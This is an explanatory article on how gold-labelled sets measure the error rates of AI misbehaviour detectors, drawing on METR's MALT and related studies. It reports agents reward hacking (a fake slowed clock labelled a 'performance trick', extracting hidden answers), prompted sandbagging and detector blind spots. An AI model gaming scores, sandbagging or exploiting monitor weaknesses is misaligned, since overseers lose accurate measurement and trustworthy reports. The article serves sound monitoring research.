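# Gold-labelled control sets and the false-positive rate of automated misbehaviour detectors

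## Detectors, gold labels and the four error rates

An automated misbehaviour detector reads a record of what an AI system did and either flags the record or lets it pass. AI developers and outside evaluators use detectors to look for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task), sabotage, deception and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The detector is usually a language model given a transcript and written instructions, but some detectors are fixed rules or trained classifiers.

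Detectors make mistakes, so the people who run them check their output against human decisions. Reviewers read tens or hundreds of transcripts and decide which ones contain misbehaviour. Each decision is treated as correct and called a gold label, and the labelled transcripts form a gold set. Comparing the detector's output with these labels gives several measures, including the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts that the detector flags. Whether that rate is trustworthy depends on where the transcripts came from and what else the gold set's owners used it for.

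### One run and one verdict

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published a labelled collection of agent transcripts called MALT, along with some examples of detector errors. METR (2025) describes one run in which an agent (a language model that can write files and execute commands) was asked to speed up a small graphics-processor program. The agent added code to its solution that replaced Python's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly. A scoring script that timed the program with this clock would record a thousandth of the true duration. In a code comment, the agent described the change as a "performance trick".

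The transcript then went to a detector, OpenAI's model o4-mini. METR cuts each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages with every chunk, so that the task description stays in view. The instructions list what counts as cheating, such as altering the scoring script or rewriting tests, and what does not, such as approximations that the task allows. The model returns a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating) and a written reason. It gave the clock run a 0, and its written reason was that the agent had improved the program by valid means without "mocking timers". The human label for the run was cheating, so it counts as a miss.

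Turning a detector's scores into flags requires choosing a threshold. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation, and at that rate its best detectors caught 87% of the reward-hacking runs and 78% of the sandbagging runs.

A detector can judge parts of a run as well as the whole. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) defines a monitor, its word for a detector, as something that maps a trajectory to a judgement about reward hacking. The paper also introduces HackBench, a test in which people have attached gold labels to single commands and the detector has to return the numbers of the commands that make up the hack. The choice of unit changes every rate that follows. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag something in about 18% of harmless 200-command runs.

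### What hangs on the verdicts

Detection errors can affect an evaluation's main result. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its standard measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes half of the time. The more than 100 tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR found more cheating in this model than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

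METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. Under that rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Discarding the runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left several of the longest and most informative tasks without data. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

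The spread comes from how METR treated the flagged runs and does not measure the errors in the flags, but it gives an idea of how much such errors could matter. The correct figure is 11.3 hours if all the flagged runs were cheating and more than 270 hours if none were. Unnoticed cheating would lower the true figure further, and neither figure includes this effect.

### The two-by-two table

Every item a detector processes is either misbehaviour or benign, and the detector either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports counts for each outcome from a small experiment. An agent had to reconcile orders with delivery records, and it could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without evidence. A program replayed each recorded attempt to determine whether the agent had cheated, and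 its result serves here as the gold label. The detector, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave the following verdicts on 58 attempts.

| | Truly misbehaviour | Truly benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 14 | 44 | 58 |

Four rates follow from the table, and each one divides by a different total.

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly misbehaving items that the detector flags: 9 of 14, or 64%.
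- The false-positive rate is the share of truly benign items that it flags: 1 of 44, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly misbehaviour: 9 of 10, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false-discovery share.
- The false-omission share is the share of unflagged items that are misbehaviour all the same: 5 of 48, or 10%.

Recall and the false-positive rate are computed down the columns, so an evaluator must first know which items are truly misbehaviour. Precision and the false-omission share are computed along the rows, so an evaluator can estimate precision directly by reading a sample of flagged records, and the false-omission share by reading a sample of unflagged ones. Prevalence is the share of all items that are misbehaviour (14 of 58, or 24%), and the flag rate is the share of all items that the detector flags (10 of 58, or 17%).

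A detector can do well on some of these rates and badly on others. Kezendirane also ran a much smaller detector, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same attempts. With one set of instructions, it caught 13 of the 14 exploits (93% recall) but also flagged 24 of the 44 benign attempts (a 55% false-positive rate), so its precision was only 35%. Of the 21 attempts it didn't flag, one was an exploit. That is a false-omission share of about 5%, which is better than Gemini's. Someone who saw only recall and the false-omission share would think the small model was the better detector.

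### Why rare misbehaviour ruins precision

Gemini's precision of 90% owes a great deal to the fact that almost a quarter of the attempts were exploits. In most real collections of transcripts, misbehaviour is much rarer. The dependence is exact:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a developer runs a detector with 85% recall over 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 (0.1%) contain misbehaviour. The detector flags 85 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign transcripts, so 85 of its 1,084 flags are right, a precision of about 8%. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the false alarms drop to about 100 and precision rises to about 46%. For at least half of the flags to be right, the detector must flag no more than about one in 1,200 benign transcripts.

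The difference between a false-positive rate of 1% and one of 0.1% looks trivial on a small gold set, but it determines whether one flag in twelve is correct or nearly one in two. The false-omission share is about 0.015% in both scenarios (15 missed cases among some 99,000 unflagged transcripts). At low prevalence, that share looks excellent for almost any detector, even one that flags nothing, for which it equals the prevalence.

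Published figures give a less extreme case. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found reward hacking in 0.7% of the runs that OpenAI's model o3 made on one of its task suites, and warned that some may have been missed. At that prevalence, a detector with the 87% recall and 5% false-positive rate mentioned above would have a precision of about 11%. The prevalence and the detector's rates come from different collections of runs, so this is only an illustration. On a labelled set with one hacking run for every ten benign ones, the same detector would have a precision of about 64%.

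### A rate under the wrong name

The term "false-positive rate" is easily misread as the share of positives that are false, and some published work uses it that way. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and their human owners watch. They had the model Claude Haiku read 44,588 posts and flag, with high or medium confidence, those that revealed personal information about the owner. People then checked a sample of the flags and rejected 45 of 376 high-confidence flags (12.0%) and 92 of 224 medium-confidence flags (41.1%). The paper calls these percentages "false positive rates".

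The denominator in both cases is flagged posts, so these are false-discovery shares, which the appendix derives by subtracting precision from 100%. The real rates can be estimated from the appendix's totals of 6,220 high-confidence flags, 3,381 medium-confidence flags and 34,987 unflagged posts. In a random sample of 361 unflagged posts, the checkers found 6 disclosures that the model had missed. Scaling up from that sample gives about 36,500 truly harmless posts, of which about 740 received a high-confidence flag. The false-positive rate is therefore about 2% at that setting, and about 6% if medium-confidence flags count too. If the printed 12% were the false-positive rate, there would be more than 4,000 false alarms instead of about 740.

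Luo and colleagues understate the other error, reporting the 6 misses in 361 as a "false negative rate" of 1.7%. A false-negative rate is normally the share of real disclosures that the detector misses (one minus recall), whereas 6 in 361 is a false-omission share. By the same scaling, the model missed about 7% of all disclosures. The main analysis keeps only the high-confidence flags, which leaves out about 32% of disclosures. These estimates are rough because they rest on six posts, but sampling noise doesn't explain the gap between 1.7% and 32%.

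The paper's own sensitivity analysis is unaffected, because it correctly treats the 12.0% as the chance that a given high-confidence flag is wrong. The figure becomes misleading when someone cites it elsewhere under the name the paper gives it. Looser statements raise a similar doubt. METR wrote in 2025 that its early methods for finding reward hacking had "a very high false-positive rate" and served only to select runs for manual review, but it gave no denominator. If reviewers find that most flagged runs are harmless, they know that precision is low, but this can happen with a false-positive rate of only 1% when misbehaviour is rare.

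### Where gold items come from

Testing a procedure on known cases is a much older practice than AI. A laboratory that tests samples for a virus also tests one sample known to contain the virus and one known not to. If the known positive tests negative, the technician distrusts the whole batch. Detector builders have borrowed the laboratory terms, calling the misbehaving items in a gold set positive controls and the benign ones negative controls.

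Companies that pay crowds of people to label data mix in questions they already know the answers to, often called "gold questions", and drop annotators who get too many wrong. Lawyers who use software to sort large collections of documents before a trial do something closer to measuring error. They label a random sample of the documents by hand, keep it out of the software's training data, and use this "control set" to estimate how much of the relevant material the software finds.

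A laboratory control is used to check that the test worked that day, and a hidden question is used to check that an annotator is paying attention. Neither has to resemble typical cases, and a good control is often unusually clear. Only the legal control set is a random sample of the material in question, so only it can be used to estimate an error rate. A gold set for a misbehaviour detector may be either a check or a random sample, and both are called "gold".

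### What makes a rate independent

An error rate counts as independent here when it meets conditions on its items, its labels and its population. These conditions apply to the whole pipeline from the raw records to the reported result: the search, the filters, the detector, the threshold, the removal of duplicates and any human review.

The gold-labelled items must not have been used to fit the pipeline, whether as examples in the detector's instructions, to choose between two detectors, or to set a threshold. METR quotes its recall figures at a threshold set on its labelled data, where 5% of the benign runs are flagged. The same threshold could flag 2% or 10% of benign runs in the next evaluation. Luo and colleagues used the same 600 checked flags to choose their high-confidence cut-off and to report the error at that cut-off. This probably biased the reported error only slightly, because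 they had only two levels to choose between, but the bias grows with the number of options.

The detector must also not influence the labels. A reviewer who has seen the detector's verdict and its fluent explanation is no longer giving an independent opinion. Kezendirane avoids this problem almost entirely, because a replay program produces the labels and the detectors have no access to them.

Lastly, the items have to come from the population the claim is about. The same experiment is weak here, as its author accepts, because its attempts come from a small model handling fictional orders with ten tools. Its 2% false-positive rate is a fair measurement for that setting, but not for, say, a month of a company's coding sessions, where benign behaviour takes other forms.

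A gold set cannot supply an independent false-positive rate for a pipeline if developers used that set to build the pipeline, tune it or stock it with known cases. A fresh sample can supply one if it represents the population in question and people label it without seeing the detector's verdicts. A detector checked only on a reused set may still be good, and the rate measured on that set may be close to the true rate, but nobody can tell how close from that set alone.

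## What a gold set is built from and what it can measure

METR was using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations before it had a collection of known cases to check them on. It built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), published in October 2025, to provide one. MALT holds 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Despite the name, people have reviewed only about a quarter of the transcripts.

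| Part of MALT | Runs | Reviewed by people? |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour or related behaviour that arose unprompted | 171 | Yes |
| Behaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | Yes |
| Confirmed benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No; METR expects 6% of the labels to be wrong |

METR has released 7,179 of the transcripts. It keeps back runs on tasks that are not already public, partly to preserve a held-out set.

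### Finding the misbehaviour

Reward hacking is rare in most collections, so reading transcripts at random would turn up very few cases. METR's staff instead looked for runs with anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "fast path", and had models classify some transcripts. A person then reviewed every reward-hacking run before it went into the set. METR found 98 runs this way in which the agent tried to bypass or ignore the constraints of its task. (METR reports 103 because it counts labels, and five runs have two.) In one run, an agent asked to speed up a training script skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model.

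The same search found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so METR produced some. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse some of them on a pretext or imitate a weaker model, all without getting caught. These prompted runs make up 90% of the misbehaviour in MALT. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was following instructions to sabotage, which would have revealed the sabotage to any detector. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It had all the reasoning traces edited, including benign ones, so that signs of editing would not identify the sabotage. METR also tried prompting models to reward hack, but this did not work very well.

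In the reviewed part of MALT, 62% of runs have a labelled behaviour. METR warns that this is not a base rate, because it chose runs for their odd scores or induced the behaviour itself. Using 62% as the prevalence would give a calculated precision of 97% for METR's reward-hacking detector, but its precision at o3's prevalence would be 11%.

The search also affects measured recall. If a hack earned an ordinary score, contained none of the keywords and wasn't flagged by the classifier, it isn't among MALT's labelled hacks, so missing it doesn't lower a detector's measured recall. The collection may even include it as a presumed benign run.

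Another approach is to write the misbehaviour from scratch. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) did this for TRACE, a collection described in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They generated coding transcripts and had three software engineers judge whether each was realistic and whether it contained a hack. The engineers accepted about 81% and agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They rejected more transcripts in subjective categories, such as manipulating the runtime. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the arguable cases that a detector will face in practice.

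### Finding the benign runs

Contractors read runs that appeared harmless and confirmed 1,014 of them as benign. In the other 8,229 runs, METR neither detected nor induced any misbehaviour.

Ideally, the benign runs would differ from the misbehaving ones only in how the agent behaved. In MALT they differ in other ways too. Of the 1,014 confirmed benign runs, 988 come from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and all but two include the model's reasoning. Of the 98 reward-hacking runs, 44 come from OpenAI's o3, and 53 have no visible reasoning. A rule that flagged every transcript without reasoning would catch 54% of the reward-hacking runs with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, without checking whether the agent cheated.

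METR's own detectors follow written instructions and were not trained on MALT, so they are unlikely to rely on this difference. A classifier trained on the set could easily learn it. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) merged MALT, TRACE and nine other public collections in *RH-Detect*. To guard against the same problem, they tested their trained detector on a collection they had left out completely, because a random split would let it exploit the formatting and labelling habits of each source.

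### A false-positive rate chosen in advance

METR tested its detectors on the reviewed runs only. Its first measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen misbehaving run higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best detector, GPT-5, reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. The reward hacking estimates are noisy because there are so few examples, and the one for o4-mini ranges from 0.79 to 0.89.

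The area doesn't depend on a threshold, so it gives no number of false alarms. To account for these, METR fixed the false-positive rate at 5%. This amounts to ranking the 1,014 benign runs by score and placing the threshold so that about 51 of them fall above it. Every detector therefore has a 5% false-positive rate on these runs, and the test measures how much of the misbehaviour also falls above the threshold, which is roughly 80% to 90% for the best detectors. Because METR chose the 5% rather than measuring it, it predicts the false-positive rate on new runs only if their benign transcripts get similar scores.

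METR's later work gives some idea of how well such a setting carries over to new runs. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran a GPT-5 detector over 385 new runs. The detector flagged 27, and reviewers judged 14 of those to be real reward hacks. The 13 false alarms are about 3.5% of the benign runs, provided the reviewers were right and the detector missed few hacks. The same detector had caught 95% of known hacks by other models at a similar setting. The false-positive rate for reward hacking on the new runs was roughly what METR had planned for.

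The sandbagging detector did worse. It flagged 7 of 51 runs, and reviewers rejected all seven flags. If none of the 51 runs contained sandbagging, the false-positive rate is 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 26%. METR does not give the threshold, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 5% setting. Also, 20 of the runs came from a test about subverting oversight, where innocent reasoning may look more suspicious than in a coding task. The figure METR quotes for this detector from MALT is that it caught 79% of the artificial sandbagging, which does not measure false alarms.

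The headline results also leave out some runs that a reward-hacking detector would be used on in practice. METR compared reward-hacking runs with entirely benign ones and excluded runs with some other label, such as giving up early. When METR included those runs, the detectors produced more false positives, and the reward-hacking results worsened most.

### When "benign" items are mislabelled

The 8,229 unreviewed runs look like a way to measure a small false-positive rate precisely, since there are eight times as many of them as confirmed benign runs. But mislabelled items put a floor under the rate that a good detector can achieve. If *e* is the share of "benign" items that are really misbehaviour, then

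measured false-positive rate = *e* × recall + (1 − *e*) × true false-positive rate

With 6% of the labels wrong, about 494 of the 8,229 runs contain misbehaviour. A detector that catches 85% of them will flag 420, and each counts as a false alarm. Even if the detector never flags a harmless run, its measured false-positive rate is 420 out of 8,229, or 5.1%. If its true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 6.0%.

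The floor also makes better detectors look worse. A detector that caught only 40% of the misbehaviour, again with no false alarms, would have a measured rate of 2.4% and would look twice as good. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes how wrong test labels cause the same effect in a different field, making a model's improvements appear as errors.

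METR's published results avoid this problem because they use only the reviewed runs, but it would affect anyone who used the whole collection. Subtracting the floor afterwards is difficult because it depends on the true share of wrong labels. The floor is 3.4% if that share is 4%, and 6.8% if it is 8%. The 5.1% is probably somewhat high for a real detector. METR's search missed the mislabelled runs, so a detector may well catch fewer than 85% of them. The 6% also presumably covers every behaviour on METR's list, including some that a reward-hacking detector isn't designed to flag.

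Errors of this size are not unusual. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets, had people check them, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong.

A builder can measure the labelling error by rereading a random sample of the items. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is about detecting deception from a model's internal activity, did this for each part of its dataset and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong overall (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%). Claude Fable 5 did the rereading, so this is strictly the rate at which Claude disagreed with the labels. If it were the true error rate among the benign items, a detector with 85% recall would have a measured false-positive rate of at least about 0.6%. That would hide the difference between a false-positive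 rate of 0.1% and one of 0.5%, which matters a lot when misbehaviour is rare.

### What a gold set does well

Gold sets are very good at showing that a detector doesn't work. Quan and colleagues tested six models on 5,021 items from six collections, using the same instructions and threshold for each model. GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of the benign items, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2%. GPT-5 Nano's rate is high enough to show that it is unusable at that threshold, even if the sample isn't representative. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a detector that failed more completely. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for failures of the agent's tools, and human grading of a sample of transcripts showed that it had almost no ability to tell the good ones from the bad.

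A gold set can also show which of two detectors is better, as long as both have processed the same items. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both have an area under the curve of 0.960 in *RH-Detect*, but Grok had an easier test because its provider withdrew it before it had finished the MALT transcripts, which were among the harder ones. Wrong labels distort comparisons less than they distort absolute rates. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that removing or correcting the errors in the ten datasets with 3.3% errors did not change the ranking of models.

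Rankings still depend on the choice of items. The four strongest detectors that Quan and colleagues tested on all six collections were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain long transcripts of agents using tools, than on the other four. GPT-5 Nano was 9.4 points more accurate on those two. Its 83.0% there was the highest of the five detectors, just above the 82.5% of Gemini, which was far ahead overall. A developer who wants to monitor coding agents would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the combined score. Quan and colleagues caution that the cause of the gap is unclear, because the two groups of collections also differ in many ways besides tool use, including length, type of misbehaviour and how people checked the labels.

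A gold set is also useful for checking whether a change has made a detector worse. The items stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the change or from random variation in the model's answers. Quan and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning from the transcripts before passing them to the detector. This raised the area under the curve for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered it for the larger Qwen Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. A developer who tested the change only on the small model would not have known that it made the large one worse. METR used MALT in the same way and found that hiding the reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking. Rewriting the reasoning to be vaguer, shorter, partly in another language or full of irrelevant detail had little effect on either.

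Lastly, a gold set can be used to estimate recall for the kinds of misbehaviour it contains, though the estimate may be rough. With about 100 reward-hacking runs, METR's 87% recall estimate has a 95% interval of about 79% to 92%, and the real uncertainty is larger because almost half of the runs come from one model. The estimate also provides little information about other kinds of misbehaviour. METR notes that its prompted examples are often obvious, that a capable agent might hide its intentions better, and that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript. During its evaluation of GPT-5, its detectors failed to flag a few obvious reward hacks that staff found by other means. METR considers good results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

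A set that contains only misbehaviour can measure recall but not the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign items that a detector flags. A detector that flags everything would get a perfect score on such a set. Even if METR added ten thousand more sabotage runs to MALT, the false-positive rate would still be measured on the same 1,014 benign runs.

### Advice for practitioners

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, April 2026) is a guide to analysing transcripts by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several other organisations. The guide uses the term "scanner" for a detector and "validation set" for a gold set. Checking the scanner is the sixth of the guide's seven steps, after building and refining the scanner and before using its results.

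The guide advises running the scanner first and then choosing the validation set from its output by stratified sampling, which means dividing the transcripts into groups and sampling from each. The groups should cover successful and failed runs, confident and borderline verdicts, and every category the scanner can return. If the scanner reports only what it flags, reviewers should also read some of the transcripts it did not flag, to find its misses. For rare behaviour, the guide suggests scanning more data, making synthetic examples, or using a broader scanner to find candidates for people to label.

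One careful reviewer may be enough for objective questions, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For subjective questions, the guide recommends using several reviewers and measuring their agreement. Ideally, reviewers should not know what the scanner decided or what result the researcher hopes for, and researchers who check their own scanners should shuffle the items. Changing the model means validating the whole scanner again, because different models can respond differently to the same instructions.

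Stratified sampling ensures that every kind of case gets checked, but it distorts the error rates unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They find that 50 of the flagged transcripts and all of the unflagged ones are benign. The validation set has 150 benign transcripts, 50 of them flagged, which gives a false-positive rate of 33%. The full collection has about 100 false alarms among 9,900 benign transcripts, so the true rate is about 1%.

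Dubois and colleagues illustrate their advice with a scanner that looks for agents refusing to do cybersecurity tasks. They found it hard to decide how large the validation set should be and chose 25% of their dataset, citing MALT, of which METR reviewed about a quarter. A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the size, because the precision of an error rate depends on the number of items reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the collection. The guide lists sample size as an open question.

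On 400 samples, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from everything else. F1 combines precision and recall and doesn't count the benign items that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the scanner's definition of an indirect refusal and ran the revised scanner on the same validation set.

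## How reusing gold items lowers the measured error

Dubois and colleagues gave their scanner a revised definition of a refusal, which was probably better than the old one. They could not measure how much better by rerunning the scanner on the same validation set, because they had written the definition with that set's transcripts in mind.

When a developer adjusts a detector using a gold set, its error rate on that set may fall because the detector has improved and will also do better on new transcripts. It may also fall because the adjustment fits only the particular items in the set. The developer can't tell which happened from the gold set alone.

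Gold items enter a pipeline in six ways. Developers put them in the detector's prompt as examples, rewrite the prompt after reading the errors on them, set the threshold on them, use them to choose between detectors, and count them in the reported totals. A published gold set can also end up in the detector model's training data. Much of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from judges, which are language models that grade the quality of other models' answers. Judges are built much like misbehaviour detectors, but the effects may be larger or smaller for detectors.

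### An ordinary review loop

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described in late 2025 how it built a system to find cheating in transcripts of its own evaluations. It started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewer models, instructing them, for example, to flag every internet search. Staff read the flagged transcripts and refined the rubric. They also ran several reviewer models on the same transcripts and rewrote unclear rules where the models disagreed. They found that the models did best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, so they compiled a list of such examples for each benchmark. CAISI recommends storing the human labels so that evaluators can reuse them for validation.

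Reusing gold items during development is a sensible way to build a detector, and most teams probably do something similar. But by the end, an early version of the system may have found a stored transcript, staff may have rewritten a rule because of it, and the prompt may now include its behaviour as an example. If the current version handles that transcript correctly, staff know that the fix still works, but they don't learn how often the system flags harmless transcripts that nobody has read.

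### Gold items as examples in the prompt

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 of 100 benign gold items, and the developer adds those five to its prompt as examples of harmless behaviour. The prompt now contains the correct label for each one, so the detector will almost certainly stop flagging them. The measured false-positive rate then falls from 5% to 0%, even if the detector treats every other transcript as before.

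Removing the five examples from the test doesn't correct the measured error, because the detector already got the remaining 95 items right, and 0 errors out of 95 is still 0%. Removing them would have been enough if the developer had picked the examples at random before running the detector.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) kept their prompt examples separate from their test items in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*. Five experts graded 30 answers from a chemistry assistant on four criteria. The researchers compared four models against these grades and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as their judge. They then drew eight prompt examples from 20 of the answers and tested the judge on the other ten. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

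The before-and-after comparison is fair, but it uses only 40 grades. The improvement equals removing five one-step disagreements on a three-step scale. The ten test answers had already been used to choose the model, which may make both figures slightly too high.

Examples also change how a detector behaves on transcripts outside the gold set. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured this with a small judge, LLaMA 3.1 8B, which had to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two people graded 200 of the answers, with another model settling disagreements, and 113 (56.5%) were accepted.

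| Examples marked "yes", out of four | Answers the judge accepted | Bad answers accepted, out of 87 | Good answers rejected, out of 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 (different examples) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

The judge accepted 76% of the bad answers when given three "yes" examples, compared with 38% to 46% for the other sets. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where the judge accepted 83.0% of answers and people accepted 63.5%. Mostly "no" examples did not lower the acceptance rate by a similar amount on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards "yes", so the "yes" examples increased the bias while the "no" examples only cancelled it.

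The result depends on a single set of mostly "yes" examples, which also contained a different mix of question types. The researchers give good reasons to think the mix can't account for a jump of 20 to 30 points, but they did not test a matched set. The effect on a misbehaviour detector is also unclear, since another model might lean towards "no". Gold sets usually contain far more misbehaviour than real logs, so a developer who draws examples from a gold set can easily end up with mostly "yes" examples.

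This effect changes the detector's true rate as well as the measured one, so it doesn't by itself make the measured rate too low. But because of it, a rate measured with one set of examples is weak evidence of the same model's rate with another set.

### Rewriting the prompt after reading its errors

A developer finds that the detector flagged an agent for deleting temporary files, and adds a sentence to the prompt saying this is allowed. The detector stops flagging that transcript. How much the true false-positive rate changes depends on how many other agents delete temporary files.

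A detector might raise eight false alarms on 100 benign items, three from common habits and five from oddities that are each very rare. If the developer writes an exception for each, the measured rate drops from 8% to 0%. A new sample of 100 transcripts will contain the common habits again, which the detector will now handle correctly, but also about five new oddities that no exception covers. The exceptions have lowered the true rate from 8% to about 5%, which is worthwhile, but the gold set shows an improvement more than twice as large.

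Exceptions can also lower recall. The detector may now miss an agent that deletes the logs of its own actions if those logs are in a temporary folder. The developer will notice only if the gold set includes such a case.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, measured how well a revised prompt works on new items. Their judges scored, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a sentence reported a list of facts. The researchers labelled 540 sentences and repeatedly revised the prompt to bring the scores of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to their labels. After fixing the prompt, they labelled another 108 sentences and tested five judges on both samples. The table gives the weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which large disagreements count for more.

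| Judge | 540 tuning items | 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell by more than a third, while the other four judges did about as well on the new sentences as on the old ones. This would be expected if the revisions partly improved the prompt's description of the task, which helped every model, and partly corrected mistakes particular to DeepSeek on the 540 sentences. The evidence is not very strong, because 108 items is a small sample. The share of sentences on which DeepSeek gave exactly the human score fell from 54.8% to 48.1%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

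The choice of judge mattered for the study's main question, which was whether models report facts less faithfully when the facts are false. DeepSeek scored sentences based on false facts 0.177 points lower than sentences based on true ones, whereas Kimi scored them only 0.049 points lower. Kochelka and colleagues point out that they would not have noticed the problem from DeepSeek's overall agreement on the tuning sample.

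### Setting the threshold

A developer who wants no false alarms on a gold set of 100 benign items can set the threshold just above the highest score in the set. The false-positive rate measured on those same items is then 0%, regardless of how good the detector is.

The true false-positive rate is higher than the measured one. If a new benign transcript from the same population is ranked by score with the 100 benign gold transcripts, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring above all the others. The detector will therefore flag about 1% of new benign transcripts on average, and there is about a 1 in 20 chance that it will flag more than 3%. When misbehaviour is rare, even 1% is enough to make most flags wrong.

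Choosing a threshold that flags some benign items biases the measured false-positive rate less than choosing one that flags none. If the threshold flags 5 of 100 benign items, the detector will flag roughly 5% of new ones on average, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 10%. METR used 1,014 benign runs to set its threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, which would narrow the range to roughly 4% to 6.5% for new runs of the same kind.

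The error can be much larger when the new transcripts are of a different kind. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used detectors to penalise a small model for reward hacking during training. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probe for coding tasks on examples of deception, sycophancy and sandbagging unrelated to coding, and set its thresholds on the same kind of data. They then measured its false-positive rate on coding responses.

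| Intended false-positive rate | Rate on coding responses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 39.7% |

Sampling error can't explain the last row. Harmless code must have a different score distribution from the harmless text in the calibration data, and this happened to make little difference at the strictest threshold.

Wong and colleagues chose the threshold for the medical conversation probe using the same data on which they report its rate. The reported rate of 10.4% therefore had to be close to the intended 10%, which makes the probe appear to do much better.

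The researchers acknowledge the same overlap for their language-model judges. They used one set of responses to choose the prompt, set the threshold and report the results. For coding, three of the four judges have false-positive rates between 3.5% and 4.7%, just under the 5% target. The fourth has a rate of 11.1%, because even the strictest threshold on its scale flagged that share of harmless responses. These figures mostly show where a threshold could be set on the scale, and don't test whether it would give similar rates on new responses.

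### Choosing the best of several detectors

Even a developer who never reads a single gold item can overfit to the set by trying many detectors and keeping the best. Take 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true false-positive rate of 5%. On 100 benign items, a version will raise five false alarms on average, but some will be lucky. The chance that a particular version raises at most one is

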